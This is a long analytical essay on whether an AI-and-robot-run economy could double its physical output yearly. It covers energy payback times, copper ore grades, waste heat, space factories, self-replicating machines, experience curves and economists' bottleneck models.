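The fourth part of *The AI industrial explosion* explains the slowdown with payback times. An industry's payback time is how long its capital must run to produce all the output that rebuilding that capital uses, directly and through suppliers. If the payback time is T years, the industry cannot grow faster than 1/T per year. Electricity's payback time is about 30 days in today's economy and 1.6 years in an all-electric economy that runs on solar panels. The longer payback time limits growth to 0.64 per year.

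Much of this difference comes from what the calculation counts as electricity. Today, the steelworks and cement kilns that make materials for a power station burn fuel directly, and the electricity payback time leaves that fuel out. In an all-electric economy, the grid has to provide this energy too.

A reader of the first part objected that four hours of battery storage is "not nearly enough" for reliable solar power. Binder agreed and added that batteries can be expensive. At 2030 costs, four hours of storage adds about six months to the doubling time. If every further four hours added as much, twelve hours would lengthen the doubling time to about two years and seven months. Factories could save on batteries by stopping at night, but would lose much of the benefit of running around the clock.

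Binder also assumes that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, so total electricity demand rises by only 42%. The ratio is reasonable for vehicles, because engines waste most of the energy in their fuel. But a cement kiln already uses much of the heat from its fuel, so an electric kiln would save far less. An economy devoted to metals and construction would probably need more electricity than Binder assumes, and so would grow more slowly.

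In a version of the model that leaves out equipment needed only by human workers, making all energy free raises growth from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year. Machine tools and steel then become the main limits on growth.

### Copper and falling ore grades

Miners usually start with the richest ore they can reach, so each further tonne of metal tends to require more rock. The average copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. A mine must now dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. If the ore contained only 0.25% copper, the mine would need 400 tonnes of rock and roughly twice as many trucks, crushers and mills.

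Smelting costs don't rise in the same way, because mines first separate the copper minerals into a concentrate of about 30% copper, whatever the ore's grade. Binder therefore assumes that only the capital needed for mining and milling rises in inverse proportion to the grade.

Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the economy's capital would mean mining roughly that much again. This table gives Binder's estimates of the mining capital needed per tonne of metal, relative to today, without new technology or substitutes.

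| Metal | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Cobalt | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium, a rare earth | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Iridium, a platinum-group metal | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

The tenfold figure for copper is doubtful because it would require another 7.2 billion tonnes, while estimates of all remaining resources, including undiscovered ones, come to 5 to 6 billion. The ore grade would also fall to about 0.15%, close to what geologists call the mineralogical barrier.

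In 1976, the geologist Brian Skinner proposed a barrier to extracting copper from rock that contains less than roughly 0.1% of it. Above that grade, the metal forms separate mineral grains, which a mill can free by crushing the rock and then float off. Below it, single copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them would mean breaking down the rock chemically. Binder cites estimates that this would take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

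An economy would probably switch to aluminium well before that point. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust and conducts 61% as well as copper of the same thickness. An aluminium cable therefore needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of an equivalent copper cable but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Aluminium motors and transformers are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones.

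Smelting aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne. Smelting enough to replace all 23 million tonnes of copper mined each year, at half the weight, would take about 170 terawatt-hours, slightly less than American data centres used in 2024. Electricity would therefore not prevent a large-scale switch, though aluminium can't replace copper everywhere.

### Why mining costs matter so little

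By Binder's count, mining makes up only about 1% of output. Tripling the price of something that accounts for 1% of costs raises total costs by just 2%. Mining matters more in a fast-growing economy, where it is about 4% of the supply chain for new capital, but the effect is still small. In his model, making copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines ten times as capital-intensive lowers growth only from 0.79 to 0.77 per year. Making oil and gas five times as capital-intensive lowers it to 0.58.

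This reasoning depends on the economy being able to get more metal by spending more, which can fail in several ways.

One constraint on mineral supply is the time it takes to open a mine. The International Energy Agency estimates that it takes more than 16 years on average to go from discovering a deposit to producing from it. Most of that time goes on exploration, permits and finance, which AI and robots could shorten. But at a growth rate of 0.59 per year, even a five-year wait for ore would mean investing for an economy 19 times as large as the current one. An industry that would take 1% of investment with no wait would then take about 16%.

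By-product metals are another weak point. Cobalt comes almost entirely from copper and nickel mines, so a high cobalt price alone adds little supply. Dysprosium, which helps magnets in motors withstand heat, occurs together with other rare earths. To get enough of it, an automated economy might have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of unwanted metals for each tonne of dysprosium. The world produces only 7 to 8 tonnes of iridium a year, enough for about 19 GW of the type of hydrogen plant that uses it.

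Cobalt, iridium and dysprosium all have substitutes, with different drawbacks. Some widely used batteries contain no cobalt, and another type of hydrogen plant works without iridium. Magnets without rare earths store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy as rare-earth magnets of the same size, so dysprosium is the hardest of the three to replace in robots.

A reader calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Nobody would need to do that for gold, since electronics use only about 300 tonnes a year and people already hold more than 200,000 tonnes, mostly as jewellery and bars. Silver is a more serious concern, because solar panels use large amounts of it and people store much less of it in vaults.

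Some materials also come largely from one place. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), the writer Ed Conway described a mine in Spruce Pine, North Carolina, as the only known large source of the very pure quartz used in crucibles for making silicon. Hurricane Helene flooded the town a few months after he recorded the interview. The quartz is a tiny part of the cost of a chip, but without it or a substitute, silicon production would stop. China has since imposed export controls on rare earths and other minerals, which could also cause shortages.

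Davidson and Hadshar, in Forethought's note, guess that resources will not hold back an industrial explosion. They point out that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used materials more efficiently and improved mining. These adjustments often took decades, but an economy that doubled every year or two would have to make them in a few years. A copper shortage should be manageable because copper has a known substitute. The greater danger is a short interruption in the supply of a minor material that nobody had thought to stockpile.

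### How much heat the Earth could take

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. World energy use is about 20 terawatts (TW), according to Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*. The Earth absorbs about 121,000 TW of sunlight, 70% of what reaches it, so human energy use adds less than 0.02% to that heat.

The table shows what happens if energy use doubles each time the economy does and all the energy comes from fuels or nuclear reactions. The last column gives the heat divided by the Earth's surface area of 510 million square kilometres.

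| Doublings | Energy use | Share of absorbed sunlight | Heat added per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 TW | 0.02% | 0.04 watts |
| 3 | 160 TW | 0.1% | 0.3 watts |
| 6 | 1,280 TW | 1.1% | 2.5 watts |
| 8 | 5,120 TW | 4.2% | 10 watts |

After six doublings, waste heat would affect the climate almost as much as all human influences since 1750 combined, which now add a little under 3 watts per square metre. It would eventually warm the planet by about 2 °C, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases. Unlike carbon dioxide, waste heat doesn't stay in the air for centuries, so this warming would fade once energy use fell.

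Six doublings would take about 180 years at the historical growth rate that Energy Central uses, tenfold per century, but only six years if the economy doubled every year.

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate how long it would take waste heat to bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. If energy use grew at a rate of 0.15 per year, it would take 67 years, and energy use would increase roughly 22,000-fold. This would require the whole world's energy use to grow as fast as AI's electricity demand. *The Kelvin Limit* notes that the Earth would become uninhabitable long before it reached that temperature.

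In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) expect waste heat to become the main bottleneck on AI in the coming decades. They argue that AI could offset some of the heat by making the rest of the economy less wasteful, for example by planning better routes for ships. But halving the energy needed per unit of output would postpone the limit by only one doubling of output.

### Why solar power adds less heat

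Fuels and nuclear reactions, including fusion, release energy that would otherwise have remained stored. Most of the sunlight that solar panels use would have warmed the ground anyway, so Zhu and Zhu call solar power thermodynamically safe. This is nearly right, but panels are often darker than the ground they cover and so absorb more sunlight.

Suppose a desert receives an average of 250 watts of sunlight per square metre, and the sand reflects 35% of it. A panel that reflects 10% absorbs about 60 watts more than the sand and turns 50 watts into electricity. A nuclear plant would release about 150 watts of heat to generate the same electricity. Solar power in a bright desert would therefore add about 40% as much heat as nuclear power, and on darker ground it might add none.

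Solar power would run short of land instead. At 50 watts per square metre, 1,280 TW would take about 26 million square kilometres of panels, or roughly a sixth of all land. The area could be smaller, because electric machines often need less energy than engines to do the same work. Even so, growth on Earth would become difficult after six to eight doublings, whatever the energy source.

### Moving production to space

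Computing is the easiest kind of production to move off the planet, because only data has to travel back. A data centre in orbit could run on sunlight that would have missed the Earth and release its heat into space. It would have to radiate that heat, because there is no air or water to carry it away. Zhu and Zhu expect gigawatts of computing to require radiators several square kilometres in size.

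A radiator at 57 °C gives off about 1,200 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so radiating 1 GW of heat in orbit would take a little under one square kilometre. The solar panels supplying that power would need more area, about 2.5 square kilometres if they convert 30% of the sunlight into electricity.

Zhu and Zhu also warn that rocket launches add heat, so an orbital data centre must run long enough to offset the heat from its own launch. If a rocket burns 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes into orbit, the fuel releases about 500 megajoules per kilogram of cargo. If each kilogram supports 100 watts of computing, the data centre would use that much energy in about two months. Launch heat is therefore a minor objection, though the cost of launches may be a more serious one.

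Moving heavy industry to space would help much less if people still wanted its products on Earth. An object in low orbit carries about 30 megajoules of kinetic energy per kilogram, and nearly all of it turns to heat on the way down. Making a kilogram of steel takes roughly 20 megajoules, so bringing it down from orbit would release more heat than making it on the ground. Factories in space would mainly make sense for goods that stay there, such as data centres and the satellites that power them. Sending solar power from orbit to Earth would not avoid the limit on waste heat either, because it would bring in sunlight that would otherwise have missed the planet.

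## How cheaper designs and better technology could speed up the loop

Binder's doubling time of about a year assumes the production methods of 2017, so his factories would still have canteens and car parks, and his trucks would still have cabs, even though robots don't need them. In the third part of his series, he works out how much faster the economy could grow if companies redesigned production for robots, using only technology that exists or once existed.

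### Factories without offices

He starts from the growth rate of 0.68 per year that he found after construction lags, but before consumption and poorer ores.

Removing everything that exists only for human workers raises the growth rate to 0.88 per year, so the economy doubles in a little over nine months. Most of the capital savings come from offices and shops. Companies also stop paying office rent and need far less management and administration. Binder takes another 10% off the cost of vehicles and factory buildings, because they would no longer need cabs or washrooms. He is more confident in this change than in any of the others, since a factory without staff clearly doesn't need offices.

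Running every plant like the best ones helps much less. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes roughly 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. But only about a third of the spread comes from things AI could supply, such as better management, research and software. The rest reflects prices, location and measurement errors. That leaves a gain of about 12% for an average plant. Binder assumes half of that gain saves labour, which robots have already made cheap.

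The differences between today's factories don't support Davidson and Hadshar's suggestion that very capable AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, although AI might run a factory better than any existing company does.

### Why a machine should not last 30 years

Suppose a company can buy a machine that costs $100 and lasts 30 years, or a flimsier one that does the same work, costs $60 and lasts five. The equal yearly payment that covers a machine's price P over n years at interest rate r is

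payment = P · r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

At 5% interest, the durable machine costs $6.50 a year and the flimsy one $13.90, so the durable machine is much cheaper. In an economy that doubles every year, $100 of capital becomes $200 after a year, which makes the effective interest rate 100%. At that rate, the durable machine costs $100 a year and the flimsy one $62.

The economy would grow about a billionfold over the durable machine's life. By its sixth year, the machine would be a tiny part of the capital stock, so the extra $40 would have been better invested in another factory.

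Engineers can reduce the cost of some things only to a point. A foundation has to carry its load even if the owner plans to demolish the building soon, and a power line has to carry its current. Binder's upper limits for each type of capital are estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and are not based on measurements. He thinks the combined figure is more reliable than the individual ones, but he doubts that engineers could reach all the limits.

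### More labour and less machinery

Binder estimates that robots and computers would do a worker's job for about 8% of today's wage. Companies could then replace an elaborate machine with several robots using simple tools. The robots are capital too, but they cost less than the machinery they replace.

Economists describe how readily companies make this switch with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of labour relative to machinery changes by a factor of x, the amount of machinery per unit of labour changes by a factor of x^σ. With σ = 0, companies can't switch at all. With σ = 0.5, if the relative price of labour falls to 8% of its former level, machinery per unit of labour falls to 28% of its former level, because 0.08^0.5 ≈ 0.28.

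In Binder's model, half the industries use less than half as much machinery per unit of output as before, and half use more than twice as much labour. He warns against taking the numbers too seriously, because economists have measured σ from small changes in wages and he applies it to a fall in wages of more than 90%.

All four changes together bring growth to 1.28 per year, a doubling time of six and a half months.

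### What old factories did better

Binder also looked for cheaper methods in the past. He used the input-output tables that the United States has published since 1947 to calculate the maximum growth rate for several different years. He found that, if labour were free, an economy using the methods of 1947 could copy itself more than twice as fast as one using those of 2017.

Manufacturers spent those decades replacing workers with machinery. A steelworks that once needed 50 people might now need five, but it ties up more capital per tonne of steel. That made sense when wages were high, but it is a disadvantage when the goal is to copy capital quickly. The older methods would need more robots to replace their workers, though, and the cost of those robots would offset part of the capital saved.

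An economy using only 1947 methods could not make robots or AI chips, so Binder imagines the economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as separate islands, each with its own methods. Only the 2017 island makes robots and computers, which it ships to the others. The islands can also trade goods that have changed little, such as electricity and aluminium, but each has to do its own construction and business services. An optimisation program finds where to make each good so that the whole group grows as fast as possible.

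Each island has to use its own year's methods throughout, so aluminium from the 1972 island comes from a smelter built with 1972 methods. Binder could compare the products of 97 of the 398 industries in the 2017 tables with those of at least some earlier years. The program gets heavy industrial goods mostly from the oldest islands and machinery mostly from the 1987 island.

| Production methods | Growth per year | Doubling time |
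|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without equipment for people | 0.88 | 9 months |
| With all four changes | 1.28 | 6.5 months |
| With all four changes and Claude's limits for cheap capital | 1.41 | 6 months |
| Mixed years, most comparable goods only, without equipment for people | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Mixed years, all 97 goods, with better management and cheaper capital too | 1.69–1.84 | about 5 months |

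The fifth row is the most trustworthy of the mixed-year results, because it compares goods in tonnes or kilowatt-hours. The last row also relies on prices adjusted for inflation, and on the assumption that good and bad factories differed as much in 1947 as they do now. Binder considers that assumption about management the most doubtful of the changes he makes to the old tables. Some of the machinery added since 1947 controls pollution, and a society might not want to give up that control.

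Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. This again assumes that people consume nothing. If they consumed as much as in his earlier calculation, with a 10% discount rate and η = 1.5, the doubling time would be roughly 7 to 14 months. He has not recalculated the cost of poorer ores for the new methods.

### Learning by making more robots

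Better technology could speed up growth further. Binder expects the assumption of fixed technology to fail within a few doublings, because AI minds would by then vastly outnumber human ones and would invent new ways of making things.

Davidson and Hadshar try to measure this effect with experience curves, which relate the cost of a product to the total number ever made. If the cost halves after every d doublings of cumulative production, then after n doublings it is

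c = c₀ · 2^(−n/d)

where c₀ is the cost at the start. With d = 3, each doubling cuts the cost by 21%. When robots and all the other capital cost half as much to make, the same economy can make twice as many, so its growth rate doubles. Forethought's research note gives values of d for several industries.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer and other hardware | 1–2.5 |
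| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Farming | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Moore's law | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |

One estimate is that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. This estimate is based partly on a figure for robots from the investment company ARK Invest, which doesn't publish its raw data.

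The next table shows one path with d = 3, starting at one year per doubling. For simplicity, the cost halves all at once after every third doubling. The last column starts at the same speed but keeps an average construction lag of six months throughout.

| Doublings completed | Size of the economy | Time per doubling in this stage | Total time | Total time with a fixed lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
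| 3 | 8 times | 12 months | 3 years | 3 years |
| 6 | 64 times | 6 months | 4.5 years | 4.9 years |
| 9 | 512 times | 3 months | 5.3 years | 6.1 years |
| 12 | 4,096 times | 6 weeks | 5.6 years | 7.0 years |

With fixed technology, 12 doublings would take 12 years. Without a lag, the stages last 3, 1.5, 0.75 years and so on, which never add up to more than six years, so the economy would become infinitely large by the end of the sixth year. This is impossible, so eventually learning must slow down or something else must limit growth. With the fixed lag, the last three doublings take three and a half months each, compared with six weeks each without it.

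### Why past learning may not carry over

Davidson and Hadshar note that their calculation leaves out factories, machines and infrastructure, which could hold back growth if they improved more slowly than robots. Binder's results show that this omission is serious. In his original model, making robots and computers free would raise growth only from 0.79 to 0.85 per year. Doubling the growth rate would also require cheaper construction, metals and machine tools.

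These are old industries, so their cumulative production takes much longer to double than that of humanoids. Construction would be the largest industry in Binder's fast-growing economy, but according to official statistics, American builders produce less per worker than they did in 1970, despite all they have built since.

A bigger problem is that experience curves measure cost in money, including wages. When a steelworks replaced its workers with machines, its costs fell along the experience curve, but it took longer to copy itself. Across the American economy, goods became much cheaper to make after 1947, while the maximum growth rate fell by more than half. Engineers in an automated economy would try to save capital instead of labour, and they might do it well, but past experience curves don't show how fast they would succeed.

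The figures for farming, Moore's law and the whole economy in Forethought's table come from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who compared productivity with research effort rather than with the number of goods produced. These figures are relevant if AI research grows in step with the economy, which is plausible. But new designs still need testing, and adding researchers doesn't make a fatigue test on a bearing finish sooner.

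Physical limits may also cap the gains from learning. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the Earth could power 10¹⁴ humanoids, a billion times as many as companies had made at the time. That allows 30 doublings, enough to cut the doubling time to hours when d = 3. But factories, mines and power stations start from a much larger base than robots, and energy use can double only about six to eight times before heat or land becomes a serious limit. With d = 3, that many doublings would make growth four to six times as fast, so a doubling time of one year would fall to two or three months. A doubling time of days would require d to be close to 1 for the whole economy, or much less energy per unit of output.

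### NASA's factory on the Moon

A smaller system might copy itself faster than a whole economy can. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, describes the best-known design for one. A rocket would land a 100-tonne "seed" on the Moon. Robots would melt the soil into a floor of basalt slabs, unpack the machinery and build a roof of solar cells. Mining robots would then dig up soil, which the factory would separate into elements and turn into parts and new machines.

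The team assumed that the seed could make 100 tonnes of its own machinery a year. If each factory builds its own copy, there are 512 factories after ten working years, producing 51,200 tonnes a year. If all the factories work together on each new one, the copies start work sooner, so there are 12,367 after the same time, producing 1.2 million tonnes a year. In the team's table, ten working years take twenty calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night.

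The study is poor evidence that machines could copy themselves in a year. According to Freitas and Merkle, the team chose the mass partly because NASA could plausibly launch it and partly because earlier studies and public discussions had used similar figures. The team chose the one-year copying time for similar reasons.

The work on closure is more useful. Earlier studies had found that space factories not designed to copy themselves could make 90% to 96% of what they needed. Engineers called the rest "vitamin parts", which included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. To raise closure, the team proposed checking whether the factory could make each of its parts, make enough of them, and make them fast enough, and adding a machine wherever it could not.

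But the new machine has parts of its own. If each part requires m new parts on average, the full parts list is 1/(1 − m) times as long as the original, so it doubles if m = 0.5 and grows tenfold if m = 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends. Ellery (2016), in *Are self replicating machines feasible*, therefore considers standard parts essential.

The NASA team aimed for 100% closure and set aside 7 of the seed's 100 tonnes for making chips. The chips of 1980 were far simpler than today's. A single EUV machine weighs more than the entire seed, so a modern version would have to use much cruder chips or bring advanced ones from Earth. Space Settlement Progress' *Bridging the silicon gap for autonomous lunar manufacturing* describes a recent design that keeps imported processors in a central machine, which directs the others.

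### Smaller machines copy themselves faster

Carl Feynman, the reader whose estimate for a machine shop agreed with Binder's, proposes a metal shed that could build a copy of itself in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*. The shed would be one metre across, weigh about 50 kilograms, and hold a small two-armed robot, a lathe, a milling machine, an oven and other tools, all about a fifth of the usual size. An AI in a data centre would control them. People would supply steel castings, electronics and other parts, and the shed would take about a month to build another.

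Feynman starts with his estimate of a year for a shop staffed by people, which a professional machinist confirmed. He divides this by five for the smaller size and by four because the machines run around the clock, then doubles it because robots are clumsy. The result is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

Smaller machines can make parts faster because their cutting tools can move at the same speed as a large machine's but have less far to go. A machine built at one-fifth scale finishes each part in a fifth of the time. It weighs only 1/125 as much, so 125 of them weigh the same as one full-sized machine and together produce five times as many tonnes a year. Small machines can make only small things, but these can include slightly larger machines, which can build larger ones still. Feynman would therefore do most of the copying at the smallest scale and build the larger machines at the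 end.

Some things work worse when they are small. Small ovens lose heat quickly, and electric motors have to be larger in proportion. Molten steel cools too fast in small amounts, so thousands of sheds would have to share one steelworks.

The parts from outside are a more serious limit. By weight, each shed is 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including the electronics. An early commenter objected that weight is the wrong measure, since the small remainder takes most of the effort. Feynman agreed that those parts are worth far more per kilogram.

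Under his plan, the number of sheds would double every five weeks, so one shed would become a thousand in a year and a billion in three. Half of the billion sets of electronics would have to arrive in the last five weeks. If each set were as complex as a smartphone, that would equal nearly six months of the world's phone production. At 3 kilowatts each, the sheds would also need more than four-fifths of the world's present electricity supply. Miniaturisation could speed up machining a great deal, but chip production and electricity supply would soon limit how fast the sheds could multiply.

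### What flies and rats show

In a Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate how fast machines could ever copy themselves. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Both animals have brains and can act on what they sense, which makes them better models for robots than bacteria, some of which double within hours. Davidson and Hadshar therefore treat doubling in days or weeks as a reasonable upper limit on speed.

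Rats prove that physics allows something so complicated to be built in weeks, at body temperature and from ordinary materials. People make nothing so complicated that quickly under those conditions. But a rat's food already contains proteins, fats and sugars that other organisms made, so a rat has low closure. A rat population can double in six weeks only while there is spare food, much as Feynman's sheds can multiply only while someone delivers electronics.

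A rat also grows its brain from the same food and with the same cells as the rest of its body, but a robot needs chips from a fab. If the economy doubled every six weeks and a fab took 16 weeks to process a wafer, the fab would have to start more than six times as many wafers as its customers currently needed. That might be feasible, but if a fab took two years to build, the economy would be more than 100,000 times as large when it opened as when construction began.

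Machines could therefore match a rat only if they built fabs in weeks or used a kind of computer that was much easier to make.

### Nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar's third stage would take miniaturisation to its limit, with molecule-sized machines building a wide range of products by placing atoms exactly where the design required. Forethought's podcast calls this atomically precise manufacturing. Small machines have more surface area relative to their volume, so they can take in material faster, and in theory they could copy themselves very quickly.

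The physicist Richard Feynman raised this possibility in a 1959 talk. Freitas and Merkle recount that he saw nothing in the laws of physics to rule out moving things atom by atom, but nobody had done it because people are too big. Physicists have since moved single atoms with the fine tip of a scanning microscope, but this is far too slow for manufacturing. A gram of silicon contains about 2 × 10²² atoms, so a machine that placed a million a second would take nearly 700 million years to build one gram. Useful production would need enormous numbers of molecular machines, and the only practical way to get them would be for the machines to copy themselves.

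The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that a general-purpose machine of this kind could not work. To control a chemical reaction, it would have to hold many neighbouring atoms at once, but its fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too thick to fit. They would also stick to the atoms they were meant to release. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had done most to popularise the idea, replied that his machines would not need fingers because they would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, as enzymes do in living cells.

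Drexler's comparison shows that molecular machines can build complicated things. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which rules out making steel and silicon, the materials that would be most useful to an automated economy. Nobody has built a molecular machine that can both copy itself and make such materials, so there is no measured copying time from which to estimate how fast this stage would be.

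## Demand, missing tasks, regulation and rivalry

Estimates that an automated economy would double every year or so assume that machines can do every job. Economists who expect slower growth mostly accept that machines will become very productive, but they think people will still do some essential tasks, which will slow the rest of the economy.

### How a few human tasks can limit output

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, divide production into tasks that machines do and tasks that people do, and assume that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A hospital with ten times as many scanners but the same number of nurses can't treat ten times as many patients. They call this a "weak link" economy, because the scarcest tasks limit its output. In its simplest form,

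Y = (w · M^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w) · H^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where M is the output of machine tasks, H is the output of human tasks and w is the weight of machine tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, here applies to machine tasks and human tasks.

Suppose machine tasks have a weight of 0.95 and σ is 0.5. Both exponents are then −1, and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.95/M + 0.05/H)

If M and H both start at 1, so does Y. Increasing M tenfold raises output 6.9-fold, and increasing it 100-fold raises output 16.8-fold. With unlimited machines, the first term disappears and output reaches 1/0.05, or 20 times its starting level, and can't go higher unless people produce more.

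A 20-fold rise is still more than four doublings. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, expect much less because they set σ at 0.3, which lowers the limit to 3.6-fold. By their formula, unlimited free software would raise American GDP by about 2% even with σ at 0.5, since software makes up about 2% of GDP. Cognitive work makes up a third of GDP, and if machines did all of it in unlimited amounts, GDP would rise by less than a fifth with σ at 0.3.

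They also used the model to explain American growth since 1950. If machines had kept improving but had never taken over any new tasks, at least 87% of productivity growth would not have happened. The estimate depends on what they call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period. In their main results, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If automation had happened half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points.

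### Whether freed workers could fill the gaps

Binder replies that automation would free workers for the missing tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone who had worked on the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

His figure of 20 has a different origin from the similar limit in the earlier example. He gets it even if machines can't make up for any missing human work (σ = 0), and the limit rises if they can make up for some. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a paper on automating AI research, gives a formula that covers both effects. If people keep a share h of the tasks and machine output is unlimited, output can rise by a factor of h^(−1/(1−σ)).

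| Elasticity σ | Limit if workers stay where they are | Limit if freed workers move to the human tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |

The last column assumes that people did all the tasks at the start. Machines already do many of them, so fewer workers could move than in that column. Even so, letting workers move makes far more difference than the choice between 0.3 and 0.5. Jones and Tonetti do let workers move in their long-run simulations, where growth is slow because machines take over the remaining tasks slowly.

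Binder's reply works best for tasks that most people could learn quickly, such as guiding a robot past an awkward cable. It fails if the missing task needs a rare skill. Even with a million former office workers available, training more people to measure a mirror for an EUV machine would take a long time, though AI coaching would shorten it. Extra workers would also do little to speed up a fatigue test that takes six months. People who had become much richer might not want the remaining jobs.

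Even where the reply works, it works only for a while. Twenty-fold growth is 4.3 doublings, which would take about five years if the economy doubled every 14 months. Binder thinks we would probably have automated the last tasks by then. He may be right, but his tables can't support that forecast about technology. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds that people could keep doing an essential physical task because automating it took too much computing power, even if a machine could do it in principle.

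The weak-link objection would affect Binder's growth rate only if the tasks that still need humans were in construction, mining, machinery or one of their suppliers. Babysitting and live music, for example, might always need humans without delaying the construction of steelworks. Binder's tables already assume the strictest kind of weak link, since they don't let a factory replace missing steel with extra electricity.

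### Why physical output and GDP can part company

Suppose an economy spends half its income on manufactured goods and half on services that only people can provide, with σ again at 0.5. Robots then multiply the output of goods by 32, or five doublings, while the output of services stays the same. The price of goods relative to services falls to about a thousandth of its former level, and people now spend 3% of their income on goods and 97% on services.

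Real GDP in this economy depends on the prices used to add up the two kinds of output. At the original prices, it rises 16.5-fold. Statistics agencies usually update the prices over time, which gives less and less weight to the fastest-growing goods. By that method, real GDP would not quite double, although the factories made 32 times as much.

Economists call the growing share of slow-improving services Baumol's cost disease. The fall in farming's share of GDP is an old example, and computing is a newer one. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people did in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive.

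Binder therefore forecasts physical output and does not convert it into GDP. Physical output is the better measure of military power, because a shell that costs a thousandth as much is just as destructive. GDP is still informative about living standards, since a family with 32 times as many goods still needs services such as nursing. But Coey (2025) argues that total growth could stagnate even as large parts of the economy are radically transformed and living standards become much higher.

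Forecasts of 3% GDP growth and of steel and machinery output doubling every year could both come true, but the forecasters also disagree about how much work machines will take over.

### What the forecasts assume about automation

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimates the productivity gain from AI by multiplying the share of tasks it affects by the average saving on each. According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, he starts with estimates that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that 23% of those would be worth automating, which leaves 4.6%. If AI cut the cost of these tasks by 15%, productivity would rise by 0.7% in total. Acemoglu forecasts a gain of less than 0.1 percentage points a year for a decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his choices and got 0.7 points a year. Acemoglu's figure may be reasonable for the AI systems of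 2023, but it has almost no bearing on an economy where robots build factories, because he assumes no such robots.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation speeds up as better machines lead to more ideas and more output. If AI continues the pattern of the past 75 years, growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people permanently keep some tasks. They call these two cases extremes and expect an outcome between them.

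Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that new ideas in this model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, while real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. He also suggests adding digital workers whose number grows with investment. Both changes would speed up growth, though he has not built the model. Models of this family can also be too optimistic, because they set no hard limit on how much research can go on in parallel, as the economist Phil Trammell notes in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*.

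In a critical essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. He expects a temporary, possibly dramatic, rise in growth, and struggles to imagine growth staying at 30% a year for long. He points out that the simple model behind explosive growth works only if doubling capital exactly doubles output. If the exponent on capital is even slightly below 1, growth eventually slows.

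Hammond's point is a good reason to distrust forecasts of unlimited growth, but diminishing returns would barely slow the first few doublings of capital. With an exponent of 0.9, output per unit of capital falls by about 7% with each doubling and takes ten doublings to fall by half. Waste heat or a shortage of land would limit growth on Earth before then.

In Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, investment buys more computing power, which lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Growth can become explosive as the share of tasks that are automated rises, so the model's results depend heavily on how much computing power full automation would take, which nobody knows.

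| Forecast | Tasks machines take over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 5% in ten years | Under 0.1 points of extra growth a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern | A slowly rising share | 2.5% growth by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, all machines like computers | A quickly rising share | Nearly 10% growth by 2040 |
| Hammond | Many, but people still limit demand | A temporary rise, to less than 30% a year |
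| Binder | All of them from the start | Physical output doubles about once a year |

The results follow the middle column closely, so Grilo can accept that Binder has shown an industrial explosion is possible and still learn little about how likely it is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a similar split in recent theory. Jones and Tonetti find that bottlenecks slow growth, while Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough.

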